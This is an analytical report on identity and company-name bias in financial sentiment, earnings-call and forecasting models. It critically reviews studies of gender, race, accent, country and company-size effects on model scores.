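In a text like the lukewarm headline, a distance of 0.002 means about 0.2 percentage points of probability move from positive to neutral. The invented drop from 0.40 to 0.29 in the Halden Motors example has a distance of about 0.06, at least twenty times the median for those pairs. So in the small classifiers, the typical identity change barely affects the score, but the median doesn't show how large the effect is in the worst cases. Hadj Kacem and colleagues also plot the distances for FinMA's and FinGPT's own probabilities,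 but don't give those medians as numbers.

### How much of the flipping comes from identity

Any change to a text can flip the sentiment label a model gives it. To attribute a flip to gender, a tester needs to know how often equally small edits unrelated to identity also flip the label. Hadj Kacem and colleagues did not make this comparison.

Swapping gender terms can produce what looks like strong evidence of gender bias unless the result is compared with the effect of edits that leave gender unchanged. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the general model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they instead reworded one sentence of each question and kept the gender the same, the model changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance.

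Making a model always choose its most probable answer, as Hadj Kacem and colleagues did, removes randomness between runs but not sensitivity to wording. Yang's team repeated an earlier study of medical advice with two Llama models. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the effect was larger than that of rerunning the same text, but only 2 of those 14 also exceeded the effect of a harmless rewording.

The share of FinGPT's 6.05% flip rate caused by identity terms therefore depends on how often harmless edits also flip its labels. If changing "Tuesday" to "Wednesday" flips 5.5% of labels, identity adds about half a percentage point, but if that edit flips only 1%, identity adds about five points. This uncertainty matters less for the small classifiers, because identity could have changed at most about 0.6% of their labels.

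Comparing the three attributes gives a rough check on whether the flips reflect general instability. FinGPT's flip rates for gender, race and body terms are all between 5.4% and 6.1%, as one would expect from a model that reacts to almost any edit. The other models flip far more often on body terms. FinBERT's rate is 1.89% for body terms and 0.25% for race, while FinMA's is 9.23% for body terms and 3.25% for race. If the edits were otherwise alike, general instability alone would be unlikely to produce gaps this large.

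These changes may not be comparable, however, because changing "he" to "she" replaces a word, while changing "man" to "autistic man" adds one and makes the sentence odd. Yang and colleagues found that larger edits flip more labels. In one of their medical tasks, 6% of labels flipped when a rewording changed 5% of the text, and 14% flipped when it changed 60%. A fair comparison for "autistic man" would add another irrelevant adjective, such as "tall man" or "married man".

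FinMA and FinGPT share an underlying architecture, yet Hadj Kacem and colleagues found only nine pairs that flipped both models. Two unrelated models with these flip rates would share around 240 by chance. Perhaps the two models have low confidence on very different kinds of sentence, or perhaps something went wrong when the researchers matched up the results. Either way, there is no sign of a common set of headlines that trigger the same bias in both.

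Low flip rates can also hide bias. Yang and colleagues asked another general model, Qwen3-32B, whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the person's gender flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did. But making the person female consistently moved the model towards "nurse" by about 0.5 on the log-odds scale, enough to turn an even chance of "professor" into 38%. The shift rarely changed the answer because the model usually assigned its answer a very high probability. FinBERT's low flip rate could hide a similar small but steady shift.

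### What the substitutions changed

Some pairs, such as those that change "CEO" to "assistant" or "American" to "Chinese", also change facts that matter to investors. Hadj Kacem and colleagues don't break down the flips by word, so it is unclear how many came from pairs like these.

Replacing words from a dictionary can also change a word that is used in an unrelated sense. Replacing "Black" with "White" would turn "Black Friday sales" into "White Friday sales", and a company that is "in the black" would be "in the white". Both results are grammatical, so a check on sentence structure would not catch them. It is unknown whether HInter made such changes here, but phrases like these are common in financial text.

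The sentences come from FinSen, a dataset of economic and market news that Liang, Li and Chen (2024) collected from the website Trading Economics for *Enhancing Financial Market Predictions*. The paper's examples include Coca-Cola's quarterly earnings, the US unemployment rate and a four-week low for Microsoft's shares. None of these mentions a person's gender, race or body. Longer entries may quote officials and executives, but it is hard to see how such texts produced more than 100,000 gender changes. Many of the race changes probably altered the nationality of a company or an economy rather than a person.

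FinSen also can't be used to tell which version of a pair the model got right. Its sentiment labels come from FinBERT, one of the models tested, and some look wrong. One of Liang and colleagues' examples, a note that Apple's shares had risen to a 35-week high, is labeled negative. The flip rates are unaffected because they only compare a model's two answers, but the labels can't be used to check whether models make more mistakes about one group than another.

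### Which way the labels moved

Hadj Kacem and colleagues count a flip in either direction as bias and don't report how many went each way. Suppose changing "he" to "she" in 10,000 headlines flips 69 labels (0.69%, in line with FinBERT's rate for gender). If 35 become more negative and 34 more positive, the changes roughly cancel out across a large portfolio. But the flip rate would be the same if 60 became more negative and 9 more positive, and companies run by women would then get systematically lower scores.

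The flips don't necessarily go against women. Most of the general systems that Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested in 2018 rated sentences about women more positively. We don't know whether financial models do the same, so the flips don't show that any group would lose from FinBERT's or FinGPT's scores.

The table's identical rows for DeBERTa-v3 and DistilRoBERTa are a more basic worry. All nine published rates match to two decimal places, and Hadj Kacem and colleagues report that the two models flipped on exactly the same pairs. This is very unlikely for two separate models with different designs and sizes (about 44 million and 82 million parameters in the versions tested). A simple mistake, such as loading one model under both names, would explain it.

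FinBERT's results are also suspiciously close to those of the other two classifiers. All three share over 94% of their flips, even though a different developer fine-tuned FinBERT. Their training data may contain similar sentences, and a few unusual substitutions could account for many of the flips in all three. Until someone reruns the test, it is safer not to treat their results as independent evidence.

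Given these problems, the best-supported result is that changing identity terms sometimes changes a financial model's label, and did so much more often in the two large models than in the small ones. The results for body terms are the most likely to reflect a real identity effect, because they differ greatly from the results for the other attributes in FinMA and in at least one small classifier. The size of any such effect, and whether it lowers or raises scores, is still unknown. The rates of label changes for gender and race are weak evidence of discrimination on their own.

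### Tests on newer models

FinBERT and the version of Llama that FinMA and FinGPT are built on are several years old but still useful for classifying financial sentiment. *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026) compares five models on 4,846 sentences from the Financial PhraseBank. FinGPT labelled 92% correctly and FinBERT 89%, while Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, two newer general models of similar size to FinGPT, labelled about 80% correctly. The comparison favours FinBERT, which was trained on the same collection, but a firm that wants a cheap classifier still has reason to use it.

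Larger general models also do well. In *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 labelled 93.6% of 2,264 PhraseBank sentences correctly, but its accuracy was not statistically significantly higher than that of the open model Qwen 2.5. These were the easier sentences, on which all the human annotators had agreed. High accuracy on them is weak evidence about bias, since a pronoun is unlikely to change the label of a clear statement about profits.

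Recent evidence suggests that general models still react to names. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models that run on a user's own computer fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. Over 300,000 responses, the models tended to choose names that were less stereotypically male, older, more popular and more often white. Gender had the strongest effect and race the weakest, and the choices depended heavily on the sentence. Choosing a name is a different task from scoring a company, so these results don't show whose headline would get the lower score.

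Nobody seems to have published a test like Hadj Kacem and colleagues' on the newest commercial models. Such a test is difficult partly because, as Yang and colleagues point out, models such as Claude don't give users the probabilities needed to calculate a Jensen–Shannon distance. A tester can still count flips, or ask for a numerical score many times and compare the averages, but detecting a small shift then takes many more runs. The closest work in finance on models newer than FinMA and FinGPT is *Argument Quality Annotation and Gender Bias Detection in Financial Communication* (2025), which tests GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 on arguments from earnings calls instead of news.

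## Scoring executives' words and voices on earnings calls

An earnings call is a conference call in which a listed company's executives discuss the latest quarter with analysts and investors. The chief executive and the chief financial officer usually read a prepared presentation, then answer analysts' questions. Sentiment models can score the transcript like any other financial text, and some also score the speakers' voices.

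A headline reveals an executive's sex through a name or a pronoun. On a call, the executive's word choice and voice can also reveal it, and replacing "he" with "she" in the transcript would change neither. Most studies therefore compare real calls by men and women, which makes it hard to separate a model's bias from real differences between the companies.

### Differences in wording

De Amicis, Falconieri and Tastan (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis and Gender Differences in Earnings Conference Calls*, applied the Loughran–McDonald word list to 77,587 calls that US companies held between 2004 and 2018. They defined tone as:

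tone = (positive words − negative words) / all words

The average presentation had 2,193 words and a tone of 0.0171, or about 37 more positive words than negative ones. After adjusting for the company's results and other factors, tone was 5.3% more positive when the chief executive or finance chief was a woman, a difference of only about two words per presentation. The difference was larger for chief executives (12.6%) and close to zero for finance chiefs.

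Companies with women in these jobs did not earn more in the next quarter, so a word-list score probably flatters them slightly.

Klevak, Livnat and Suslava (2024), in *Gender Difference in CFO Communication*, found instead that female finance chiefs were less optimistic than male ones and gave more numbers. It isn't clear why the two studies' results differ.

The two studies also differ on how the market reacts. CFO Dive, describing an earlier version of Klevak's study, reports that shares rose 2.7% on the day of the call when a female finance chief was among the most upbeat, compared with 1.7% for upbeat men. De Amicis and colleagues found that the executive's gender had no effect on abnormal returns over two days. They didn't test whether the same tone moved prices more for one sex than the other, so both results could be right.

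Transcripts also include analysts' questions. In De Amicis's sample, these were 33% less positive when a woman was presenting. But analysts' average tone was only 0.002, so the gap was less than one word in a thousand, and it was not significant before adjusting for other factors. IR Impact's *Female CEOs face more aggressive questioning from male analysts, finds research* (2022) describes a study of 39,209 calls in which male analysts were 7.9 percentage points more aggressive towards women chief executives than towards men. A system that scores the whole transcript would count some of that hostility against the company. Scoring only the executives' answers would help, although a hostile question may still draw a more defensive answer.

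### Ratings after a prejudiced prompt

Language models can also judge how convincing an executive is. In *Argument Quality Annotation and Gender Bias Detection in Financial Communication*, Mays Al Rebdawi and Alaa Alhamzeh had three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, rate 2,184 arguments from 80 calls by Apple, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft. The models, all now superseded, scored each argument from 0 to 2 for strength, specificity and persuasiveness, and 0 or 1 for objectivity.

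The researchers first collected ratings without mentioning gender. They then repeated the exercise twice, attributing every argument first to a female company representative and then to a male one. For these repeats, they also changed the system message (the model's standing instructions) and added a prejudiced sentence to the prompts. They chose the sentence because it drew more biased answers from ChatGPT in trials.

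The table shows how far the ratings moved on average, in either direction, from those given without a gender.

| Model | Speaker's stated gender | Strength | Specificity | Persuasiveness | Objectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Female | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 | Male | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 | Female | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 | Male | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
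| GPT-4o | Female | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | Male | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

A figure of 0.19 means the rating changed by a point for about one argument in five. Gemma 2 shows the clearest difference by gender. Its ratings for strength and persuasiveness changed about twice as much for men as for women, and the changes for men, in roughly 450 arguments, were mostly increases. Al Rebdawi and Alhamzeh interpret this as a sign that the model undervalues women's arguments.

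They call GPT-4o the most biased of the three because its ratings changed most. But the ratings changed almost as much for men as for women, which looks more like sensitivity to the prompt than to gender.

The study measures how the models respond to a hostile prompt. It can't show how they would respond to an analyst who simply asks for a rating, because it added gender, the prejudiced sentence and the new system message all at once. Some ratings would have changed even without these additions, and Llama's small shifts could easily be noise. When the researchers ran the original prompt three times at the same settings, agreement between runs was 0.63 to 0.75 for Llama 3.1 and 0.87 to 0.89 for Gemma 2, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

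### Errors in predictions from voices

To score a voice, a program typically cuts the recording into short clips and measures each one. Common measures include pitch, loudness, jitter (the variation in timing from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next) and shimmer (the same variation in loudness). Developers hope that these features reveal stress or doubt that the speaker doesn't put into words.

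Sawhney, Aggarwal and Shah (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Bias in the Multimodal Analysis*, describe their work as the first study of gender bias in predicting share volatility from the audio of earnings calls. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that 13 of 26 voice features differed significantly between men and women. Men's voices had more jitter and shimmer on average. If a model associated jitter with risk, it could rate a calm man as riskier than an equally calm woman.

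Oddly, average pitch did not differ significantly between the men's and women's clips, although women's voices are generally higher. The men's clips did contain fewer vibrations, as expected of lower voices, so the pitch measurements may be faulty.

The main test used 559 calls held in 2017 by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. Only 11.8% of the speakers were women. The model, MDRM, uses the audio features and FinBERT's numerical representation of the transcript. It forecasts risk rather than scoring sentiment, predicting the logarithm of the share's volatility (how much its daily returns vary) over the days after the call.

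Sawhney and colleagues measured the average squared error on 112 calls held out of training. The gap is the error for women minus the error for men.

| Days after call | Men's error, text and audio | Women's error, text and audio | Gap, audio only | Gap, text only | Gap, text and audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.603 | 0.898 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.345 | 0.457 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
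| 15 | 0.272 | 0.552 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 30 | 0.165 | 0.308 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The model was less accurate for women in every case. Sawhney and colleagues conclude that voice features perpetuate gender bias, since the accuracy gap was wider with audio alone than with text alone. But adding audio to the text model narrowed the gap at three of the four horizons. Voices also can't be the whole explanation, because the text model uses no audio and still shows most of the gap.

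Differences between companies may partly explain the larger errors on women's calls. *Same Company, Same Signal* (2024) found that models that predict volatility from transcripts did relatively badly in 2019 and 2020, when the dataset had few earlier calls by the same company. A simple average of the company's past volatility had the same weakness. If transcript models work partly by recognising the company, their errors could be larger on women's calls because those companies have fewer earlier calls in the data or are more volatile.

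The sample of women is also tiny, at 16 calls, or 14.3% of the test set. If the model underestimated volatility by a factor of five on one of them, that call alone would add (ln 5)² / 16, or about 0.16, to the women's average squared error. That is more than half of the three-day gap with text and audio. Because squared errors have no sign, the table also doesn't show whether the model overestimated or underestimated the risk of women's companies.

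Sawhney and colleagues provide better evidence in a second experiment, in which they changed the ratio of men to women in the training data. The gap was much smaller with equal numbers, so a shortage of women's calls in training probably contributes to it, though it may also have other causes.

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *AMA-LSTM*, tested a model on the same collection of calls and a larger one of 3,443. They used adversarial training, in which a program repeatedly makes the small changes to the inputs that most increase the model's error, and the model learns to predict well despite them. The three-day gap fell from 0.24 with the most accurate earlier model to 0.19 in the first collection, and from 0.31 to 0.23 in the second. Combining text and audio again gave a smaller gap than either alone, this time at every horizon tested. The gap in the larger collection also makes it less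 likely that Sawhney's result from 16 calls was due to chance.

### Newer voice models

Developers now have more reason to use sound. In *Lie to me*, Chen and Zhang (2026) tried to predict from 1,039 calls which companies would later notify the US regulator that their accounts would be late. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a language model that answered 45 yes-or-no questions about each exchange in the transcript scored 0.55, while an audio model averaged about 0.85 over three training runs.

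Chen and Zhang attribute the audio model's success to the way managers handle questions. But a version that averaged the sound over the whole call, ignoring the order of the conversation, did about as well as the full model in the main run. Such an average could also reflect the speakers' sex, accents or the quality of the phone line. The study doesn't break down its errors by sex or accent, so it is unclear whether the model raises more false alarms about some speakers than others.

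Other systems label emotions. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Sound of Risk*, assign each audio clip one of seven emotions and convert it into fixed scores. "Neutral" gets 0 for tension and 0.5 for stability, while "fear" gets 1 and −1, the extremes of both scales. A small difference in voice that changes a clip's label from "neutral" to "fear" would therefore change its scores sharply. In their tests on 1,795 calls, these scores helped predict volatility but not whether shares would rise or fall.

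Misreading a manager's voice could be costly, since *Fear Cautions, Anger Commands* (2025) found that investors react negatively when a machine detects fear in managers' voices. Such errors may also differ by sex. Outside finance, *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) found that general models made systematic errors when rating the intensity of emotion in videos, and that these errors differed between male and female speakers. The study measured errors against human ratings, which may also be biased.

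### Rising intonation

Uptalk, a rising tone at the end of a statement, shows how hard it can be to separate bias from information. *Market Reactions to Gendered Speech Patterns*, by Divakaruni, Fritsch and colleagues, measured it in calls by 2,993 US companies between 2010 and 2019. Women used it more than men when answering questions. When women used more of it than expected, analysts became more likely to recommend selling the shares. Men's uptalk had no such effect over the period as a whole.

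Women's unexpected uptalk also predicted lower earnings in the next quarter, while men's did not. Divakaruni and colleagues conclude that the analysts' response, which could look like prejudice, was mostly rational and, if anything, too weak. A model that marked down everyone's uptalk would penalise men for a habit that doesn't predict their companies' earnings. Marking down only women's uptalk might improve the forecasts, but the model would then treat the same sound differently depending on the speaker's sex.

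Dealers widen the gap between the prices at which they would buy and sell a company's shares when they see more risk. Divakaruni and colleagues also found that this gap grew by 37% on average when the speaker changed from a man to a woman. A one-standard-deviation rise in uptalk at the same moment added only another 4.9%, so this result is harder to explain by uptalk. The gap may also widen because companies give women the questions that involve bad news. The researchers can't rule that out, though they think it unlikely for chief executives.

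*Do analysts share Mark Zuckerberg's preference for 'masculine energy'?* (The Irish Times, 2025) describes a related study of nearly 5,000 calls, which also found that downgrades and share price falls were more likely when women chief executives used uptalk. The study found no such effect for women whose speech was less typically female.

### Accents

Goizueta Business School's *Accentuating the Positive* estimates that foreign-born chief executives run as many as 9% of US companies, but nobody seems to have published a test of whether an executive's accent changes how a model scores a call. The closest evidence is about speech recognition, which turns the audio into a transcript.

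In *Earnings-22*, Del Rio, Ha and colleagues (2022) ran commercial speech recognition on 125 English-language calls by companies from 27 countries. The best system they tested made significantly more errors on calls from Asian, Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking, and other Romance-language countries than on calls from mainly English-speaking ones. Only the Asian result would survive a strict correction for the six comparisons. They also inferred accents from where each company was headquartered, which will be wrong for some speakers.

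Some of the errors affected words that matter for sentiment. The systems had trouble with "grew" in some calls by French, Italian or Greek companies, with "higher" in some calls by Russian or Polish companies, and with "better" and "won't" in some calls by companies from Ghana or Nigeria. If the transcript loses "grew", even an unbiased sentiment model will miss the good news. As with dialect in written posts, the bias comes from software that handles one group's English less well.

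These systems are several years old, and newer tests provide little evidence about accents. In *Earnings25*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that the best of four systems got about 6% of words wrong on recent calls, ignoring capitals and punctuation. But 94% of those calls came from US companies, and the researchers restricted a second test set to US companies partly to reduce variation in accent. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) tests British accents in finance, but for voice assistants rather than earnings calls.

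Accent could also affect a score for clear speech. *On Earnings Calls, It's How Managers Say It*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Bok Baik and three colleagues, describes an algorithm that rates how easily average listeners could understand a manager, based on pronunciation, fluency and diction. Prices took a few days to adjust fully after unclear calls. The algorithm may well give lower scores to managers with strong foreign accents, but the researchers don't say in this summary whether they checked.

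Human listeners don't seem to penalise foreign accents on earnings calls. Barcellos and Kadous (2022) tested this in four experiments in *Do Managers' Nonnative Accents Influence Investment Decisions?* An earlier summary of the research, *Do Managers’ Foreign Accents Influence Investment Decisions?*, reports that investors were more willing to back a chief executive with a non-native accent, but only when the call contained bad news.

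The University of Rhode Island's *URI professors answer the question* (2026) describes a similar experiment with about 290 people. Anis Triki and Devendra Kale used AI to give the same chief executive an American, Indian or Kenyan accent on a call about correcting past accounts. Participants invested more of a hypothetical $10,000 when they heard the Indian or Kenyan accent, but only if the executive had a good reputation. If real investors behave like this, a model trained on share-price reactions could learn to favour foreign accents.

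## Scores that depend on the country or the company named

A company's name or home country can suggest the origins of the people behind it, even in a text that mentions no one. Readers may guess the founder's ethnic origin from a name like Okafor Foods, and they will assume that most of the staff of "a Turkish retailer" are Turkish. If a model gives such companies lower scores for the same news, people of those origins could be harmed, for example because their employer has to pay more to raise money.

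A company is not a protected group, and its owners and staff may come from anywhere, so bias against a company is only loosely linked to bias against a group of people. Company names also carry financial information. A 5% fall in sales is good news if investors expected a 10% fall, so a different score may be justified when a model recognises the company. This makes it easier to show that a name changes a score than to show that the change is unfair.

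### Early tests of buy and sell

Chuang and Yang (2022), in *Buy Tesla, Sell Ford*, tested two small models for preferences between companies. For each of 2,653 listed US companies, they compared the probabilities of "buy" and "sell" filling the blank in "We should ___ the [company] stock". One model was BERT, and the other was a FinBERT trained on annual reports, analysts' reports and earnings calls, not the sentiment classifier of the same name.

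The sentence contains no news, so Chuang and Yang reason that an unbiased model would put the chance of "buy" near 50% for every company. FinBERT's average was above 90%. They suggest this is because people generally write more positively than negatively, and analysts' reports may be more positive still. A tilt toward "buy" that applies to every company matters little to a trader choosing between them. The differences between sectors were much smaller than this tilt. The probability for financial companies was about 0.9 percentage points lower than for other companies in both models, and for materials companies it was 2.2 points higher in BERT and 1.1 in FinBERT.

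Individual company names could make a larger difference. In another test sentence, FinBERT predicted that Tesla's shares would "increase" and Ford's would "decrease". Chuang and Yang worry that if investors rely on such models, the less favoured companies will struggle to raise capital. But filling a gap in a sentence is a different task from scoring a news story, and both models are old, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

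### The same results with and without a name

For *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024) collected passages about business performance from the results that Tokyo Stock Exchange companies published between 2019 and 2023. Seven general-purpose language models rated the sentiment of each passage twice.

Both prompts tell the model to act as a financial analyst and rate the sentiment of a sentence from 1 (bad) to 5 (good). One introduces the text as a sentence about financial performance. The other introduces it as a sentence about the financial performance of a named company. The company-name bias is the difference:

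company-name bias = score with the name − score without the name

If a passage gets 3 without the name and 4 with it, the bias is +1. The table gives the share of passages whose score rose, stayed the same or fell when the prompt included the name.

| Model | Passages rated both ways | Rose | Unchanged | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10,249 | 13.0% | 82.2% | 4.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10,241 | 15.7% | 67.4% | 16.9% |
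| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10,240 | 7.5% | 83.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10,249 | 7.3% | 88.5% | 4.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9,950 | 8.4% | 87.0% | 4.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10,192 | 3.0% | 80.7% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1,876 | 1.1% | 97.2% | 1.7% |

GPT-4o changed about 18% of its scores and GPT-3.5 about 33%. Qwen2-7B looks the most stable, but it gave usable answers to both prompts for fewer than a fifth of the passages. Nakagawa and colleagues conclude that better models are less biased. The results for the two GPT models and the two Claude models fit that conclusion, but Gemini 1.5 Pro changed more scores than the cheaper Flash model.

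Nearly all the changes were of one point. That is still large, because one point on a five-point scale corresponds to 0.5 on a scale from −1 to +1, and in the Halden Motors example an average of 0.15 was enough to trigger a purchase. However, whole-number ratings exaggerate some of these changes. When a model's rating is on the border between 3 and 4, a very slight influence can move it a full point, just as it can flip the label of a borderline headline.

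Among the scores that changed, 73% of GPT-4o's rose, while 84% of Claude 3 Haiku's fell. A shift that goes mostly one way may have little to do with the particular company named. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, may rate a passage more harshly when the prompt mentions any company, which would hardly change how companies rank against each other. A tester could check this by inserting an invented name, or another company's name, and seeing whether the score moves just as far.

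Some scores would probably also have changed if the researchers had run the same prompt twice, as some of GPT-5.1's labels did in Wagner and Metzler's reruns. Nakagawa and colleagues don't report how often their models' scores change when the prompt stays the same, so the 18% for GPT-4o is an upper limit on the share of scores that the name changed.

The sample passage that Nakagawa and colleagues print, from Nissan's results, mentions "The Nissan Group". If they left such names in the text, the "unnamed" scores were based on passages that still identified the company, which could also have hidden some of the bias.

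A real reaction to the name could also come from look-ahead bias rather than prejudice. The passages date from 2019 to 2023, so a model given the name could use what it has learned about a recovery after the announcement. But the task is to rate the sentiment of the sentence, not to make a forecast, so the rating shouldn't depend on what happened to the company later.

### Large and small companies

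Nakagawa and colleagues compared companies whose scores rose when they were named with those whose scores fell, using 20 standard measures of company characteristics, including size. They conclude that GPT-3.5 gives smaller companies lower scores when the text names them.

Their table shows the opposite. Companies whose GPT-3.5 scores rose were smaller on average than those whose scores fell, with average sizes of −2.02 and −1.80 (a lower number means a smaller company). A second measure of size gives the same result, at −1.10 and −0.69.

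In the other six models, unlike in GPT-3.5, the companies whose scores rose were larger on average than those whose scores fell. The difference was 0.12 for GPT-4o, 0.33 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.63 for Qwen2-7B, but only 0.02 to 0.07 for the other three. Qwen2-7B's figure is based on only 52 changed scores, and the researchers don't report whether any of these differences is statistically significant.

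Other preferences reversed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. With GPT-3.5, naming a company was more likely to raise its score if its shares had recently done badly, while with GPT-4o this was true of companies whose shares had done well. GPT-3.5's pattern may partly be an artefact. Companies in trouble publish gloomier results, which start with low scores, and a low score has more room to rise than to fall. If the ratings are partly random, some of these scores will rise on the second attempt whatever the prompt contains. This doesn't explain GPT-4o's pattern. A firm that tests one version of a model can't assume that the next will favour the same companies.

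Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison on models released in 2025 or 2026. The closest later work, *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025), studied the preferences of language models in investment analysis. Kong and colleagues report in their review that the models tended to favour the shares of large companies when the evidence conflicted. They also cite a finding that models become more confident as company size increases. They suspect that this is because large, surviving companies appear far more often in training text than small or failed ones.

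A confidence filter could therefore drop more of the news about small companies, as it could with posts in dialect. Company size isn't a protected attribute, but this could still affect some groups of people more than others if those groups mostly own or work for smaller firms.

### Countries in headlines

Two studies changed the country in economic headlines and kept the rest of the text the same. Choczyńska tested GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, on Polish economic news. The model consistently gave the same sentence different scores depending on the country mentioned. References to gender and political parties also changed some scores, but the effects were much weaker. She proposes masking countries and nationalities before scoring.

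For *Fair Finance*, a master's thesis at Lund University, Fröderberg (2025) turned a hand-picked set of financial headlines into templates and filled them with Eastern or Western place names. FinBERT tended to score the Eastern versions higher. RoBERTa, a model with a similar design, scored the Western versions higher, and base BERT favoured neither. The differences between versions were statistically significant, though even a tiny difference can reach significance in a large set of generated headlines.

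Fröderberg suggests that the bias arises in fine-tuning, because FinBERT was built from BERT, which looks neutral. That is plausible, but base BERT doesn't come with a sentiment classifier, so it may look neutral only because its scores contain little sentiment of any kind. The opposite results for FinBERT and RoBERTa matter more in practice, because a trader who replaced one with the other could reverse the direction of the bias without knowing it.

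Neither result shows whether the models are unfair, because a well-informed forecaster might react differently to an interest rate rise in Turkey than to one in Switzerland.

### ChatGPT and DeepSeek on Chinese companies

*When LLMs Go Abroad* (Cao, Wang and Yi, 2026) compared an American model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with a Chinese one, DeepSeek R1. The researchers gave both models the names and ticker symbols of 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, but no news to score. The models had to predict each company's share price and earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares) at the end of 2024, about six months after their training data ended. They also wrote a short description of each company, which the researchers scored with the Loughran–McDonald word list.

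GPT-4.1, the American model, was more optimistic than DeepSeek. Its price forecasts were 2.4 renminbi higher on average, a difference equal to 12.5% of the average actual price. The published averages imply a mean forecast of about 22.0 renminbi from GPT-4.1 and 19.6 from DeepSeek, compared with an actual mean price of 19.3. GPT-4.1's forecasts also had larger errors, and its descriptions were more positive.

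GPT-4.1's earnings forecasts were also higher, by 0.40 renminbi per share, but the reported errors for these forecasts look wrong, so the price results are more reliable. The errors imply that DeepSeek's forecasts were off by about 2.7 renminbi per share on average, even though the companies earned about 0.6 and the forecasts averaged about 1.

Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to missing news. Between June 2022 and June 2024, the average company in their sample appeared in 27 substantial articles in the Chinese media and fewer than two in the American media. The Chinese articles were also more negative on balance. For each company they calculate:

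negative-news gap = (Chinese negative articles − US negative articles) / (Chinese negative articles + US negative articles)

A company with nine negative articles in China and one in the United States has a gap of 0.8, close to the sample average of 0.78. A second gap measures positive news in the same way. When nearly all of a company's bad news had appeared only in China, GPT-4.1's forecast was about 3 renminbi above DeepSeek's. When the good news had appeared only in China, GPT-4.1's forecast was about 0.7 renminbi below DeepSeek's. So the American model did not favor all Chinese companies, and it underrated some whose good news the American press had missed.

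The researchers then added summaries of the Chinese news to both models' prompts. GPT-4.1's price forecasts fell by about 3.2 renminbi, DeepSeek's hardly changed, and the difference between the two was no longer statistically significant. Letting the models search the web reduced the difference by 78%, and prompting in Mandarin reduced it by about a third. The difference was also smaller for Chinese companies with a US listing, and the models' forecasts for 5,844 American companies didn't differ significantly. A newer model, GPT-5 nano, was still about 1.7 renminbi more optimistic than DeepSeek.

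Together, these checks make missing information a convincing explanation. They also suggest that the problem may be smaller for sentiment scoring, where the model is given at least some of the news. But one headline contains much less information than two years of summaries, and adding a name changed some of the scores in the Japanese test even though the models had the text of the results.

The most relevant check for fairness used 100 invented companies with Chinese-sounding names. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek gave them similar forecasts, and Cao and colleagues conclude that such names don't trigger the optimism by themselves. But the check only compares the two models with each other, so it would miss a bias they share, such as both lowering their forecasts by 10% for every Chinese-sounding name. Finding a penalty for ethnic origin would require comparing the same model's forecasts for invented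 Chinese-sounding and English-sounding names. With only 100 companies, the check could also miss a modest difference between the models.

Cao and colleagues also look for signs that human analysts picked up the optimism. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, analysts at US brokerages became more optimistic about Chinese companies relative to analysts in China. The researchers call this only suggestive because they don't know which analysts used AI. The estimated shift was 0.0040 of the share price for Chinese companies and 0.0026 for American companies. The American figure was not statistically significant, but the two figures may not differ reliably.

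### Describing the investor instead of the company

Identity can also appear in the prompt outside the text being judged. In *Same Claim, Different Judgment*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had 22 general models decide whether financial claims were true or false, then repeated the test with the same claims after adding a description of an investor or a market. The descriptions covered six regions and combinations of ethnicity and religion, such as a Chinese Buddhist retail investor or an African Christian company owner.

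This tests judgement about truth, not sentiment, and the identity is that of the person in the scenario, not the company in the claim. It is relevant to trading firms that include a client's or analyst's background in their prompts.

Liu and colleagues measure bias as the change in the F1 score when they add the description. On true claims, scenarios set in mainland China or elsewhere in Asia generally lowered F1, and American ones mostly raised it. Ethnicity and religion had different effects depending on the person's role:

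| Identity in the scenario | As a retail investor | As a company owner |
|---|---|---|
| American | Higher F1 | Higher F1 |
| Chinese Buddhist | Lower | Lower |
| Chinese Christian | Lower | Higher |
| Arab Muslim | Lower | Higher |
| African Christian or Muslim | Lower | Higher |
| Latino or Hispanic Christian | Lower | Higher |

Liu and colleagues write that the models consistently underestimate Chinese identities, but their results don't support this for company owners, since F1 rose for Chinese Christians and Chinese Muslims in that role. "Underestimate" is also misleading, because a lower F1 means that the models judged the claims less accurately, not that they rated the person less favorably.

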